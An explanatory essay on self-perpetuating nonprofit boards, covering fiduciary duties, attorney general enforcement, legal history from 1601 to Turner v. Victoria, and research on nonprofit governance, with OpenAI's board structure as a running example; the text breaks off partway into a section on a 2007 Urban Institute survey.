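# Self-perpetuating nonprofit boards and who holds a mission-driven organisation accountable

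## What a self-perpetuating board is and how it works

A self-perpetuating board is a governing board whose directors elect their own successors. The remaining directors fill any vacancy, and when a director's term ends, the board decides whether that director stays. No shareholders, members or other outside voters take part. Many American universities, hospitals, museums and foundations work this way. A few bodies with power over large companies do too, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the trust that appoints most of the directors of its rival Anthropic.

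The form is legal. Moore and Ryan, in *A Framework for Analyzing Nonprofit Governance and Accountability Policies and Strategies*, describe a system in which a nonprofit must state its purposes and name its officers, but may then adopt almost any internal structure, from a small self-perpetuating board to a federation in which every member votes. The choice matters most when outsiders think a board has gone wrong. Nonprofit Quarterly (2002) opened an article about boards with five questions for people in power from Tony Benn, a British Labour politician. The last was "How do we get rid of you?" Four practical questions about directors cover much the same ground: who chooses them, who can remove them, who sees what they do, and who can take them to court. In an ordinary company, shareholders have a role in all four. On a self-perpetuating board, the directors themselves choose and remove directors,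 so any outside check has to come from publicity or a court.

### Charities and what their boards decide

A charity is a nonprofit organisation with a legal duty to serve a public purpose and no right to pay profits to the people who control it. California courts read "charitable purpose" broadly to include education, religion, health, the relief of poverty, and other purposes that benefit the community, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. A charity may earn more than it spends, but it must keep the surplus for its work. Its assets must also stay in charitable use permanently. Directors may dissolve a charity, but they must give what is left to another nonprofit with the same or a similar purpose. About 135,000 charities are on California's register, and registered charities took in more than $236 billion in 2017. The Massachusetts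 Attorney General's Office tells board members that people are often surprised by how broad the category is, since it includes even the largest universities.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit of this kind. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., which became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. Its founding papers are public because it had to file them with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation, OpenAI existed to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. The certificate irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to charitable purposes. It also ruled out capital stock, so OpenAI had no owners in the usual sense.

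The board has authority over the organisation. California's statute, quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director*, lets directors delegate daily management to almost anyone as long as the board keeps "ultimate direction". Directors typically hire the chief executive, approve senior officers' pay and judge the organisation's performance. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Nonprofit Board Responsibilities* (2017) lists board decisions ranging from insurance to dissolution, including changes to the number, qualifications and powers of the board's own voting members. OpenAI's bylaws, its internal rules, let the board remove any officer with or without cause. Its directors used this kind of power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

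### How directors get their seats

Some charities have members who elect the board. In nonprofit law, a member is a person with a legal right to vote for directors. A museum membership does not usually give that right. Some members can vote for only part of the board. At the Open Source Endowment Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit, members elect certain directors and have no other statutory rights as members.

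An outside body can appoint a board's directors instead. According to OpenAI's *Our Structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that has run the business since October 2025. The Foundation's board elects its own members, so a self-perpetuating board still chooses OpenAI Group's directors.

A seat can also come with an office. Connecticut's governor, for example, sits on Yale University's board while in office. Lawyers call such directors *ex officio*.

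The remaining method is election by the sitting board. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, write that nonprofit directors choose their own replacements, "usually, themselves". That is too broad for charities with voting members, but it fits OpenAI, whose documents show how the board elects its own members.

### A vacancy, step by step

OpenAI's certificate says that the corporation has no members. Its bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, seem to conflict with this because they create a membership, but only directors belong to it. A person becomes a member when elected to the board and stops being one when they leave it. Fried and Reiter credit this rule to the certificate, but it is in the bylaws. As members, the directors have the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, set the size of the board at between one and seven, and amend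 the bylaws.

Directors lose their authority when they leave the board. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former director, later sued the organisation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) summarises their account, in which Musk was a member only until he resigned in February 2018 and Zilis only until she resigned in March 2023.

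A vacancy on this board opens when a director dies, resigns or loses the seat, or when the members raise the authorised number above the number serving. Large boards usually have a committee search for nominees. OpenAI's bylaws allow such a committee but prescribe no nomination step, so a director can propose anyone.

Electing a director takes a majority of the directors present, and a majority of those in office makes a quorum. On a full board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can elect a colleague. The new director serves out the unexpired term and then stands for election every year, with no term limit. If the board does not elect a successor, the director stays on.

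Removing a director is even easier. The members can do it at any time, with or without cause, and a majority can do it in writing without a meeting or prior notice to the rest. When the same people act as the board, they can make a decision without a meeting only if everyone consents, so approving a contract in writing was harder than removing a director. The 2017 form lists three directors, Christopher Clark, Musk and Altman. Under these rules, any two of them could have removed the third by signing a document.

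Many boards move more slowly, because they stagger their terms. Take a board of nine on which three seats expire each year, and suppose it splits five to four over the direction of the charity. The five vote together, and each director votes until a successor takes over. One way the seats might fall is this:

| Annual election | Seats expiring | Vote | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two dissenters, one of the bloc | 5–4 | 7–2 |
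| Second | One dissenter, two of the bloc | 7–2 | 8–1 |
| Third | One dissenter, two of the bloc | 8–1 | 9–0 |

The order in which seats come up doesn't affect the result. Every seat comes up once in three elections, and the bloc always has at least five votes, so all four dissenters are gone by the third.

Small changes in the rules do make a difference. If outgoing directors could not vote and the first three seats to expire all belonged to the bloc, the dissenters would outvote the remaining two and could end up with seven seats. If election required six of nine votes, the bloc's five directors could not replace anyone, and the dissenters would stay on because no successors had been elected. At the other extreme, OpenAI's rules do not require a majority to wait for an election.

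In a charity with the same nine seats but several hundred voting members, the five could still outvote the four at board meetings, but the members would elect the directors. If the members sided with the dissenters at the first election in the table, they would re-elect two of them and replace the one bloc director whose term is up, leaving the bloc with four of the nine seats within a year.

### Duties, and how far courts defer

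Directors who answer to no electorate still owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of people who manage something on behalf of others. The duty of care requires directors to be as attentive as an ordinarily prudent person would be in their position, which includes making reasonable inquiries. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and in what they believe to be the organisation's best interests. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Board Member Duties & Responsibilities* takes both definitions from California's statute. Many lawyers add a duty of obedience, which Lorman (2018), a legal training firm, defines as acting within the organisation's purposes and making sure it pursues its mission.

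A charity's purpose shapes its directors' duties. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) write in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that OpenAI's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charitable foundation have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets. OpenAI accepted similar terms in the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), under which the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

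These duties govern how directors decide more than what they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally decline to second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made in good faith and on reasonable information, even if it turns out badly. Moore and Ryan see the same restraint in government: the state checks loyalty and care in a limited way and largely leaves efficiency, effectiveness and the choice of priorities to the board. The five directors in the example breach no duty by voting out the four, provided they honestly believe the newcomers will serve the charity better. This deference has limits. In Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), academics and former OpenAI employees opposed a plan to restructure the company. The letter cites *Oberly* for the rule that even disinterested approval does not make a transaction binding if it clearly threatens the charitable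 purpose or the charity's assets.

### What shareholders have and beneficiaries lack

A shareholder who dislikes what a company's directors are doing can vote against them, sell the shares, or sue. If enough shareholders sell, the share price falls, and a buyer may see a bargain in taking over the company and replacing the board.

A charity's beneficiaries have no vote unless the bylaws make them members, and they have no stake to sell. Many states also bar broad classes of beneficiaries from suing, which leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. Moore and Ryan give the example of a foundation that exists to "advance the welfare of mankind", which not everyone may sue for falling short even though everyone is its beneficiary. OpenAI's later statement of purpose is similar: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable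 work) benefits all of humanity.

Charities generally have to disclose their purposes, officers and finances to state and federal regulators, and beneficiaries can read much of this because it is public. Donors, staff, clients and journalists also press for explanations, and Moore and Ryan think most nonprofit leaders are reluctant to refuse them even where the law would allow it. Some directors still feel little of this pressure. Nonprofit Quarterly's article reported on 12 boards in New York and Connecticut, observed in 1999 and 2000. Of the 58 board members interviewed, over 70 per cent thought they were accountable only to their own board or to nobody. One board president said "we are accountable to ourselves" because the organisation had no membership, which is roughly the legal position. Twelve boards are too few to represent the whole sector.

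The public benefit corporation, or PBC, puts a public purpose inside a company that has shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, it is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in its certificate. OpenAI Group is a PBC. (California, confusingly, uses the same name for its standard nonprofit charity.)

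Shareholders in a PBC keep all three levers. To sue over the directors' balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries as such. They meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They must report on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders unless the company's own rules require publication. Not for Private Gain objected that only people with a financial reason to favour profit could sue. That is correct on the text of the statute, which is why it matters so much whether a charity or ordinary investors choose a PBC's directors.

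### The case for the form

People who set up a self-perpetuating board usually want the insulation it provides. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders had thought a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for their mission. Not for Private Gain quotes a blunter remark Altman made in 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

The same insulation can also shield a board from pressure by donors and cautious accountants. One of the boards in the *Nonprofit Quarterly* study debated a programme that had lost money for four years running, with a loss of $500,000. A director moved to close it, but after 45 minutes the others voted to continue because clients needed the service and the organisation could bear the cost. Investors with the power to replace that board might well have done so.

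There is also an argument against letting politicians choose the directors. A government that did so would in effect be choosing among causes, and Moore and Ryan ask who could decide whether a society most needs more orchestras, more care for people with AIDS or more campaigners for women's rights.

The more ordinary reasons for letting a board choose its own members are continuity and expertise. Staggered terms keep most of a board in place from one year to the next, which suits a purpose meant to outlast its founders. The board can also recruit people with skills it lacks, without requiring them to campaign for a seat. The OpenAI Foundation's directors, for example, have included a retired Army general, Paul Nakasone, and a computer scientist, Zico Kolter. Where membership is open and members elect the board, a determined faction can sign up enough supporters to win an election.

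Fried and Reiter are unconvinced by this design, at least where such boards control companies with outside investors. They argue that it depends on a belief that self-appointed people can represent society, and they call those people "agents without principals". Benefit to society is too open-ended a goal to build incentives around, so the directors may do too little for the mission or damage it by doing too much. Their evidence comes from three companies, so we can infer little from it about museums. But the nine-seat board has a version of the same problem even without investors, because its insulation protects whichever side has five votes, and the four members who lose their seats may have been more faithful to the charity's purpose.

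## How enforcement was left to the attorney general, 1601–2023

Responsibility for correcting charity boards in England and America has shifted over four centuries. Parliament sent commissioners, founders appointed inspectors, and in 1816 a state legislature tried to add its own directors to a board. In the United States, the state attorney general is now mainly responsible, though a few other people can sue in limited circumstances.

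### Commissioners, visitors and Dartmouth College

Parliament passed the Statute of Charitable Uses in 1601 to deal with trustees who misused charitable gifts. Lawyers remember it mostly for its preamble, a list of good causes that includes the relief of the poor, the repair of bridges and the marriages of poor maids. Judges have used the list ever since as a guide to what counts as charitable. The rest of the Act let the Lord Chancellor send commissioners into a county to summon a jury, hear evidence about misused gifts and order trustees to put matters right.

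These commissions died out in the eighteenth century, and the usual remedy became a suit in the Court of Chancery by the attorney general on the Crown's behalf. That remedy was older than the Act. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) dates it to the fifteenth century.

The 1601 Act excluded the Oxford and Cambridge colleges, as well as other colleges, hospitals and free schools whose founders had appointed their own overseers, called "visitors". A visitor could inspect the institution, settle its disputes and remove people who broke its rules, and the ordinary courts would not reopen the visitor's decisions. In *Philips v. Bury* (1694) the House of Lords upheld a bishop who, as visitor, had removed the head of Exeter College, Oxford. American founders more often incorporated a board of trustees to govern the whole institution. Courts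 then treated the trustees as the visitors, so the trustees were responsible for inspecting their own conduct.

The royal charter of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, granted in 1769, named twelve trustees and let them fill their own vacancies. After the trustees dismissed the college's president in 1815, the state legislature rewrote the charter. It raised the number of trustees to 21, had the governor and his council appoint the new ones, and added a board of 25 overseers with a veto. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the charter, the seal and the account books.

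The trustees of Dartmouth College lost in New Hampshire but won in the US Supreme Court. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the college's charter was a contract and that the Constitution barred a state from impairing it. He reasoned that the trustees represented the donors and students under that contract, because the donors had kept no interest in the money they gave and no individual student had a right that a court could enforce.

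The decision stopped legislatures from packing a private charity's board unless the state, when granting the charter, had reserved the power to amend it. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that exception in a separate opinion, and many states began to write such a reservation into new charters. Story also noted that a court could still correct trustees who abused their trust, but someone had to bring the case, and Marshall's reasoning had ruled out most possible plaintiffs.

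For a time, it was unclear whether American courts could enforce charitable trusts in states that had dropped the English statute. The Supreme Court cast doubt on this in another 1819 case. Lott and colleagues explain that it reversed course in 1844, holding that such trusts were enforceable at common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case. The attorney general's power rests on that common law, and most states have since written the power into statute. New Hampshire, which had lost the Dartmouth case, was the first to do so, in 1943.

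### Why beneficiaries and donors usually cannot sue

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular case to court. The beneficiaries of a private trust, such as a family's children, have it because the trust deed identifies them and the money is theirs. A charity's beneficiaries are usually an indefinite class. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Justice Roger Traynor explained that usually nobody in such a class is willing to take on a lawsuit or able to represent the public properly, so the law gives the attorney general the task.

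In 1997, Connecticut's highest court turned away a donor's lawsuit, even though donors are easy to identify and often know exactly what they were promised (FindLaw, *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport*). The Herzog Foundation had agreed to match up to $250,000 for scholarships in medical education for disadvantaged students. The university raised its half and received the foundation's money in two payments, in 1987 and 1988. It spent the grants on nursing students, then closed its nursing school in June 1991 and told the foundation five months later. The foundation alleged that the university had mixed the fund with its general money and spent it, and asked the court to make the university restore the fund or transfer it to another charity.

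The court did not decide whether the university had done this. It held that, at common law, a donor who completes a gift cannot enforce its terms unless the donor reserved a right to do so, such as a right to take the property back. The foundation relied on a state statute that let a charity drop a restriction with the donor's written consent. A lower court had thought it odd to require a donor's consent but give the donor no remedy when a charity went ahead without it. In response, the higher court cited the drafters' comment that the donor "has no right to enforce the restriction".

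Tax law is part of the reason for that commentary. A donor can deduct a gift only after giving up control of the money, and the drafters did not want a donor's power over restrictions to put the deduction at risk. Reserving a right to reclaim the gift can also endanger the deduction, so the donors' exception may be expensive to use. A dissenting justice complained that the ruling let a university get away with "double crossing the donor" unless an elected attorney general chose to act.

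Trust law has moved somewhat in donors' favour. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute in force in 30 states by Lott and colleagues' count, lets the person who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. But most large charities are corporations, and an ordinary gift to a corporation does not make the donor the creator of a trust. Elon Musk's lawsuit later tested how far these limits applied to his gifts to OpenAI.

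### Plaintiffs with a special interest

Courts make an exception for people whose stake in a charity differs from the general public's. The best-known example involved Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington, D.C. In an early order, Judge Gerhard Gesell (1973) summarised the patients' claim that they had paid too much because certain trustees had conspired with their own businesses. The hospital replied that patients had no right to sue. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Rules on Who Can Sue Are Constantly Evolving* (1998), Gesell found that the patients had "a sufficient special interest to challenge the conduct of the trustees".

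The trial showed that the board had barely functioned. According to Tyler's *Legal Summary of Stern V. Lucy Webb Hayes School* (2019), two trustees, the administrator and the treasurer, ran the hospital almost alone between the early 1950s and 1968. Years could pass without a meeting of the committees responsible for its finances and investments. The hospital kept large sums in accounts that paid little or no interest, some of them at banks where trustees held positions.

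In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries* (1974), Judge Gesell rejected the conspiracy claim but found that the trustees still in the case had failed in their duty to supervise the hospital's investments. He judged them by the standards for company directors, which are looser than those for trustees. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Brakman Reiser and Brody, 2005) still cited the case for that approach. Gesell removed nobody and awarded no damages, but he ordered the hospital to adopt a written investment policy and its trustees to disclose their business ties.

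Patients who pay a hospital's bills are unusually easy to identify as a group. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the District of Columbia's appeals court let elderly widows challenge the closure of a home meant for women like them, stressing that the class was small and sharply defined and that the closure threatened the charity's existence. A charity for the benefit of all humanity has no such class, so its beneficiaries would struggle to use the exception.

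### Directors who sue their own board

Sitting directors have a much better claim to be heard. *Holt* arose from a merger of the osteopathic and mainstream medical professions. Osteopathic medicine gives special weight to the muscles and skeleton and to manual treatment. In 1961, 23 of the 26 trustees of an osteopathic college in Los Angeles decided to turn it into a conventional medical school. They dropped "osteopathic" from its name and sought accreditation from the mainstream profession. The other three sued to stop them, arguing that the college had raised its money, and held more than $1.5 million, for teaching osteopathy.

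California's attorney general had already reviewed the plan and concluded that it would not harm the public interest. He declined to sue and argued that nobody else could. Ten years earlier, a California appeals court had applied this rule even to a charity itself, barring it from suing its former directors over money they had allegedly squandered.

Traynor disapproved that decision and let the three trustees proceed. He wrote that the attorney general had asked the wrong question, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would benefit the public. The attorney general had also told the court that he had no information about whether the college was diverting its assets. Trustees are well placed to know this. They are few and already responsible for the charity, so letting them sue would not expose it to lawsuits from many outsiders.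 The attorney general would still take part in the case on the public's behalf.

Justice McComb dissented. The statute required the attorney general to correct departures from a charity's purpose and mentioned no one else, and McComb thought any change should come from the legislature. In 1978, the legislature gave directors an express right to sue.

The new law did not cover what happens when a board gets rid of a director who is suing it. That question reached California's Supreme Court in a case involving the Conrad Prebys Foundation, whose directors were its only members, as under OpenAI's bylaws. Prebys, a philanthropist, had cut his son Eric out of a trust whose remaining assets were to go to the foundation. After Prebys died in 2016, Eric threatened to contest this. Four of the five directors favoured a settlement, and one of them, Laurie Victoria, was also the trustee who would make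 it. The trust paid $15 million, with $9 million going to Eric and the rest to taxes. The fifth director, Prebys's partner Debra Turner, opposed the deal and sued her colleagues in May 2017 for breach of trust and self-dealing.

At the board's election that November, the four defendants nominated and seconded one another. Nobody nominated Turner, who had said she wanted to stay, and she lost her seat. The defendants then argued that without a seat she no longer had standing to sue, and two lower courts agreed.

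In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, writing for a unanimous court, reversed the lower courts. California's company law says that a suit on the company's behalf may be "instituted or maintained" only by a shareholder, which suggests that the shareholder must keep the shares throughout. The charity provisions say only that a director may "bring an action", and Turner was a director when she brought hers. A shareholder who sells also loses any financial interest in the outcome. Charity directors are mostly unpaid and never had such an interest, so losing their seat does not change their reasons for suing. Most importantly, the lower courts' rule would have let directors accused of wrongdoing end the case by voting out the accuser.

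The defendants proposed letting an ousted director continue a lawsuit after showing that the board had acted in bad faith. Guerrero rejected this compromise because a plaintiff can rarely prove why colleagues voted as they did. A director who resigns voluntarily may therefore also continue a lawsuit.

In *Turner*, the court took Turner's allegations as true to decide whether she could sue, and did not decide whether the settlement was improper. The ruling protects only a director who has already filed. A majority that suspects a lawsuit is coming can still try to remove the dissenter first, which would be easy under bylaws like OpenAI's original ones. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, would let some directors sue even after losing their seats for trying to correct the harm. Courts in New York and Arizona have reached results like *Turner*'s, but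 most states have not addressed the point.

### Suing with the attorney general's permission

People without standing of their own can apply to become relators, private persons who sue in the attorney general's name. In California an applicant must serve the request on the proposed defendant, who has 15 days to object. A successful applicant posts a $500 undertaking and agrees to pay the costs of the case. The attorney general can rewrite the complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage.

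The lower court in *Turner* thought the relator process gave an ousted director enough protection. The attorney general disagreed because his office would have to monitor every such case. Guerrero added that relators pay for the suit, may not recover their lawyers' fees even if they win, and do not appear to have the right to ask a court to remove a director. Relator suits extend the attorney general's reach a little, but they don't help when the attorney general has decided not to act.

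### How many people do the enforcing

Lott and colleagues, working for Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, surveyed state charity offices in 2013 and 2014. They counted about 355 staff in 48 states and other jurisdictions. That figure includes accountants, investigators and support staff as well as lawyers, and it covers agencies outside the attorney general's office. The attorneys general's own offices looked like this:

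| Charity staff (full-time equivalent) | Attorney general offices |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 16 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 9 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 6 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 3 |
| 10 or more | 7 |

Twenty-five of the 41 offices had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff to cover all the charities in the state. In some, the lawyer who handled charities also handled consumer complaints. Just over half of the offices reported no change in staff since the 2008 recession and 31 per cent reported an increase, so the recession had not caused the low numbers.

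The few staff available split their time between boards and other work. When the researchers asked officials in 39 offices about their most common enforcement work, 62 per cent named fundraising abuses and 36 per cent named governance. Officials may also be unaware of a board's decisions. Three-fifths of the jurisdictions required charities to register. Around two-fifths of the attorneys general's offices had a right to notice of a merger or dissolution, but only 14 per cent had a right to notice when a charity amended its articles of incorporation, the document that usually states its purpose.

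These figures are more than a decade old. The Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* updated its companion guide to state charity law in 2019, but the guide does not update the staff numbers. More recently, in *Turner*, California's attorney general told the court that he could not "work alone", although his charity office is one of the better-staffed in the country. Charities registered in the state then held more than $850 billion.

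### What the tax authority checks

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, also supervises charities, because they pay no income tax on most of what they receive and their donors can deduct gifts. It checks whether a charity has a qualifying purpose and pursues it, whether insiders are taking its money, and whether it campaigns for candidates or lobbies too much. It can tax insiders on excessive benefits and withdraw a charity's tax exemption. Most charities other than churches must file an annual return. The fullest version, Form 990, reports the charity's finances, directors, key employees and dealings with related parties, and anyone can read it.

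The form also includes questions about governance, such as whether the charity has a conflict-of-interest policy, but according to the form, tax law does not require such policies. The IRS does not choose directors or decide whether they took enough care. It also generally does not hold a board to the charity's original purpose if the new one is also charitable. In *Holt*, both an osteopathic college and a conventional medical school could have qualified for exemption, so the change the three trustees opposed would have made little difference to the IRS. Withdrawing an exemption is also a poor way to correct a board, because it costs the charity money and leaves the directors in place.

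State and federal regulators have overlapping powers over self-dealing, political activity and the closing of a charity. Brakman Reiser and Brody describe work by the legal scholar Norman Silber, who warned that each regulator may assume the other will take the lead, so that neither does. Members of the public can rarely use the courts to make regulators act. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that poor patients had no standing to challenge the tax treatment of hospitals that had turned them away.

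### One enforcer or several

The main argument for leaving enforcement to one public official is that lawsuits cost charities money. If anyone who might benefit from a charity could sue it, directors would spend donations on lawyers, and people with conflicting ideas of the mission could pull the charity in different directions. In *Herzog*, associations of colleges and schools predicted a flood of "time-consuming, fact-sensitive litigation" if donors could sue. The court agreed but cited no figures, and the argument is weaker against a donor with a written agreement than against an outsider with a grievance.

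The argument is even weaker against directors, for the reasons given in *Holt*, and any money they recover in such a suit goes to the charity. Guerrero saw no reason to expect many meritless cases from directors who lose their seats.

The staffing figures make it unlikely that most states could watch their charities closely, but they do not measure how much misconduct goes uncorrected. The Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* suggests that resources may affect enforcement, but its data cover the kinds of action that offices take, not how often or how forcefully they act. More staff would not solve every problem. In *Holt*, for example, the attorney general had looked at the plan but applied the wrong legal test.

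Politics can lead attorneys general to enforce too little or too much. Most states elect them, and the lower court in *Turner* acknowledged that political concerns may discourage the investigation of "respectable trustees and corporate officers". An ambitious attorney general may instead be too eager to intervene. Brakman Reiser and Brody cite a 2003 press report on the ethical doubts raised when attorneys general in Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Illinois pressed for changes on the boards of nonprofits they had investigated. These examples show that the risk is real, but they don't establish how common it is.

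The evidence favours letting directors sue alongside the attorney general, while the worry about harassment applies more strongly to suits by the general public. Proposals for charity commissions or wider standing seek a compromise. But a director's right to sue helps only if some director disagrees with the rest and is willing to go to court. On the nine-seat board described earlier, the majority had replaced all four dissenters by the third election. If none of them had sued by then, the attorney general might have been the only person left who could.

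## What theory and surveys found about boards that nobody elects, 1980–2026

If outsiders can rarely sue a charity's directors and only the board itself can vote them out, a lot depends on how well the directors govern when left alone. In the early 1980s, scholars asked how hospitals, universities and relief agencies survived without shareholders to watch their managers. Later researchers asked boards what they did and found that many did rather little.

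### Why people might trust an organisation without owners

The most influential explanation of why nonprofits exist came from Henry Hansmann, a law professor. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) starts from buyers who cannot check what they are paying for. Suppose a company offered to send a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The buyer never meets the children, so the company could send less milk, or none, and its owners could keep the difference. Hansmann calls this problem "contract failure". A charity is safer because the law stops the people who control it from keeping the surplus. He finds the same problem in nursing homes, where residents may be too ill to judge their care, and in medical research, where donors cannot tell whether their gifts paid for any extra work.

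This argument requires very little of a board. The directors must obey the ban on paying out profits, or somebody must make them, but they need not be shrewd or hard-working. A board that never stole anything but approved whatever the chief executive proposed would meet the requirements. Hansmann lists the self-perpetuating board as one of several permissible arrangements, and his theory doesn't depend on any of them. He gives more attention to enforcement, and argues that donors and customers should be able to sue.

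Critics of contract failure theory have mostly attacked its account of customers. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, accepted a version of the theory for donors but thought it confused the analysis of nonprofits that serve their own customers. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofits control companies that make beer and furniture, which buyers can easily judge. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. The dried-milk example holds up better than the rest because its donor has no way to check.

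### How a board could work without shareholders

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the result. The owner of a small firm can safely do all four, because the owner also bears the losses. Fama and Jensen argue that where managers do not bear the losses, the board has to approve decisions and check the results, and different people have to propose the decisions and carry them out.

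A company can let its managers sit on the board and nominate the outside directors because the threat of a takeover keeps the managers in check. A charity faces no such threat, so Fama and Jensen expect its board to have few or no voting employees and to consist mainly of substantial donors who serve without pay. People who keep giving their own money or time have a reason to watch how the charity uses it, and their presence reassures other donors. On this view, self-perpetuation helps protect the charity because those donors, rather than the managers, choose new board members.

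Donors may know little about the work they oversee. Fama and Jensen note that university trustees rely on faculty committees and outside reviewers, and that fixed terms for presidents and deans force a formal evaluation at regular intervals.

Their general argument is that a form of organisation that survives must be delivering what people want at the lowest price. Survival is weaker evidence of this for charities than for companies, because an endowment or a tax exemption can keep a badly run charity going for decades. But the theory also makes testable claims about who sits on nonprofit boards and how they behave.

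### Dent's comparison with companies

In *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders* (2014), the law professor George Dent concluded that charity boards were generally worse than company boards. He described them as poorly informed, unsure what their job was and prone to squabbling. He also found that chief executives dominated them and, in practice, chose the board as much as the board chose them. His findings bear on a long-running argument among corporate lawyers over how much power shareholders should have. One camp thinks investors press for quick profits and that directors would plan more wisely without them. If so, char­ity boards should be models of patient, far-sighted management, because charities have no shareholders.

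Dent's evidence is mostly the opinion of people who study and advise nonprofit boards. He found nobody who thought charities were better governed than companies. Such broad agreement is some evidence, although people who write books on improving boards may see an unusually large number of bad ones.

Dent also considers other explanations for the difference. Company directors get paid, but he doubts that the fee matters much to people who are already well off. Boards of both kinds meet about seven times a year, and their directors face little risk of personal liability. Most outside directors of companies own few shares. That leaves election by shareholders as his main explanation, yet those elections seem a mild threat by his own figures. Of 17,081 nominees for US company boards in 2012, 61 failed to win majority support, and only six stepped down or were asked to. Dent replies that even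 a failed challenge embarrasses directors, and that the occasional takeover keeps others alert.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that charities differ from companies in much more than their boards. A company's directors can look at profits and the share price, but the directors of an orchestra or a shelter have no single measure of how the chief executive is doing, and would not have one even if thousands of members elected them. Dent himself says that directors who are unsure of the goal rarely challenge the person running the organisation. His evidence cannot separate the effect of having no voters from the effect of having no clear measure of success.

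Hwang and Lund reject his conclusion that only shareholders can supervise managers. They argue that a sincere purpose can partly replace shareholders' supervision, because it gives managers a direction, motivates staff and lets outsiders point out when the organisation strays. They concede that such success is hard to measure. They cite figures showing that 0.9 per cent of for-profit hospitals close each year, compared with about 0.2 per cent of nonprofit ones. Patients may well prefer a hospital that stays open, but a low closure rate could also mean that nobody is forcing bad hospitals to change.

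### Hospitals as a closer test

Hospitals allow a better comparison than Dent's because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals do much the same work. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, found that nonprofit hospital boards had less industry expertise and weaker incentives. Their chief executives' pay and job security also depended less on performance. Nonprofits in poor financial shape were half as likely to be taken over as comparable for-profits. According to a Cato Institute brief of the same title on this research, nonprofit hospital systems have 19.8 directors on average, while for-profit systems have 9.

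These results support Dent on discipline, but the nonprofit boards had more employees on them than the for-profit boards, which fits poorly with Fama and Jensen's theory that they should have hardly any. The takeover results also show the limits of what an owner would add. A hospital's performance on non-financial measures was unrelated to whether another organisation acquired it, so takeovers did not single out hospitals that were failing in that part of their mission.

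Kessler and Wygal (2024), in *Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay*, compared nonprofit hospitals with one another, so ownership type did not vary. Hospitals whose chief executive sat on the board had higher prices, operating margins and chief executive pay. Their quality was slightly better, but their service to low-income patients was slightly worse. Kessler and Wygal think this is probably because managers were helping to supervise themselves, as Fama and Jensen would predict. Another possibility is that chief executives of prosperous hospitals have the bargaining power to obtain both a board seat and higher pay.

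Outside supervision seems to help somewhat. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, reports that stronger state oversight reduces some of the extra costs at nonprofit hospitals without crowding out their mission, but cannot fully replace the discipline an owner would impose. Most attorneys general have few staff for this work, so many charities probably don't get oversight that strong.

### What 5,100 nonprofits reported

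Hospitals are unusually large and commercial. The fullest evidence on the wider sector comes from an Urban Institute survey published in 2007, the first nationally representative study of nonprofit governance in the United States. *Boards as an Accountability Mechanism* (Ostrower, 2014) revisits the survey, for which Ostrower was lead researcher. More than 5,100 organisations took part, a response rate of 41 per cent, and rated how actively their boards carried out 11 roles.

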